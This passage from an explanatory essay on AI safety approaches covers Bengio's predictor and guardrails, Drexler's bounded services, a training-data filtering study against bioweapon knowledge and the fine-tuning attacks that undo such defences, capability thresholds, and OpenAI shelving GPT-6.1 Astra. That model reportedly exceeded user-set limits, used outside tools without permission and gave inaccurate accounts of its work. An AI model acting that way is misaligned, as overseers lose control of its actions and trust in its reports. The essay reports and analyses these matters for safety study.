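This deals with the magnets better than with the choice of thoughts. If choosing thoughts well takes planning, then a network that does it well must do some planning, whatever code surrounds it. The Sokoban network learned to plan although nobody had built a planner into it. Bengio and colleagues concede that a hidden goal could in principle form inside the network, and they rely on the theorem to argue that a dangerous one is unlikely.

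Researchers still disagree about whether a system that plans in order to predict would use planning only for that purpose. They could test this by training a predictor on fixed data and checking whether it ever gives a less accurate answer that would influence its users in some consistent direction. If it did this more as it became more capable, that would be strong evidence against Bengio's position.

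LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio set up to develop the idea, has a more modest immediate aim, which The Logic reports is to build a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a guardrail can't reliably block every harmful request to a model more powerful than itself, and that a guardrail of equal ability would leave little reason to use the untrusted model. The second objection is weaker, because a company may still want an agent to do work that a predictor can't.

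### Many limited services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed dividing the work instead. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a bounded task, limited resources and a deadline. To develop a drug, one service might suggest molecules, another predict their side effects and a third plan a trial, while people choose between the options. Other services could design and test better AI. Unlike Bengio's predictor, each service may plan, but none needs a goal that outlasts its task.

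Drexler's proposal requires separable tasks, which are easier to achieve than separate mechanisms. The same network could suggest molecules and predict side effects, as long as each job ended properly and carried over only what people had approved.

The main difficulty is commercial, because a set of services that hands each decision back to people is slower than an agent that does the whole job. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete such services for reasons like this. Developers have since moved in the direction he expected, and now sell agents that work for long periods without supervision. Drexler could correctly reply that companies are free to choose a different design, but a company that did so alone might lose customers.

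### Leaving out one kind of knowledge

A developer who wants an agent might still try to leave out a particular dangerous skill. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons if it never read about the subject. It focused on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Developers usually suppress such knowledge after the main training, but attackers can undo this with a few hundred steps of further training.

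The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. To build a filter, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents about risky biology, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage, so it removed only 5.0% of the documents in that stage. Filtering increased the total computation by less than 1%.

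O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about harmless biology related to weapons work. Many of the original questions were easy to guess, since choosing the longest of the four answers got 46% right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a second version of the test, which didn't show the options together, the filtered models scored at about chance level. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

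The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge. The researchers trained them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and the models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the best rival method but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

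However, the filtered models could still use such knowledge. They did well when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract that contained the answer. In Cattell's terms, they had lost some crystallised intelligence but kept their fluid intelligence. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts how a trained network processes a chosen topic, stopped them from using the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

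O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, and that an attacker who can run 100 can probably run many more. Suitable text may be harder to get, since the documents and tests they used cost over $200,000 to produce. Their models were also small and weak, so the experiment can't show whether a much more capable model would work out the missing facts from the rest of biology.

Filtering training data seems to work less well on behaviour than on factual knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude, or try to help with a harmful request, without any precise knowledge. If they are right, developers can't filter out a tendency to deceive the way they can filter out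 knowledge of virology.

### Thresholds for each ability

AI companies set many of their safety rules by ability, so a model can pass the threshold in one field but not in another. In 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity.

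How much one result reveals about the others depends on how closely the abilities rise together. Suppose a model scores two standard deviations above the average model on a cybersecurity test, and the threshold on a biology test is 1.5 standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the model also crosses the biology threshold is as follows:

| Correlation between the two tests | Expected biology score (standard deviations above average) | Chance of crossing the threshold |
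|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7% |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 75% |

The middle row is close to the average correlations between ordinary benchmarks. If the general factor is strong, a company whose models cross one threshold should expect them to cross others soon, and will find it hard to improve a model's medical ability without also improving its grasp of dangerous biology. But even at a correlation of 0.9, a quarter of such models would stay below the biology threshold, so companies would still need a test for each ability. These correlations also describe models trained in the usual way. A model trained on filtered data could have a high general score but very little knowledge of viruses.

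### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

A threshold for what a model can do doesn't cover what it tends to do. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits users had set. In some tests it carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

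The case fits the orthogonality thesis in a limited way, because the model became more capable without becoming more likely to follow its instructions. All the reported behaviour could have served the tasks the model was given, so the case doesn't show that it had a goal of dominating anyone. The behaviour is closer to Bostrom's other point, that exceeding one's limits can be useful for almost any goal.

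Ability and obedience may also be harder to separate in training than in theory. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. A model that is rewarded for getting past obstacles may learn to treat a missing permission as another obstacle, though OpenAI is still investigating the cause. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though that model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, but it held back GPT-6.1 because of how the model behaved.
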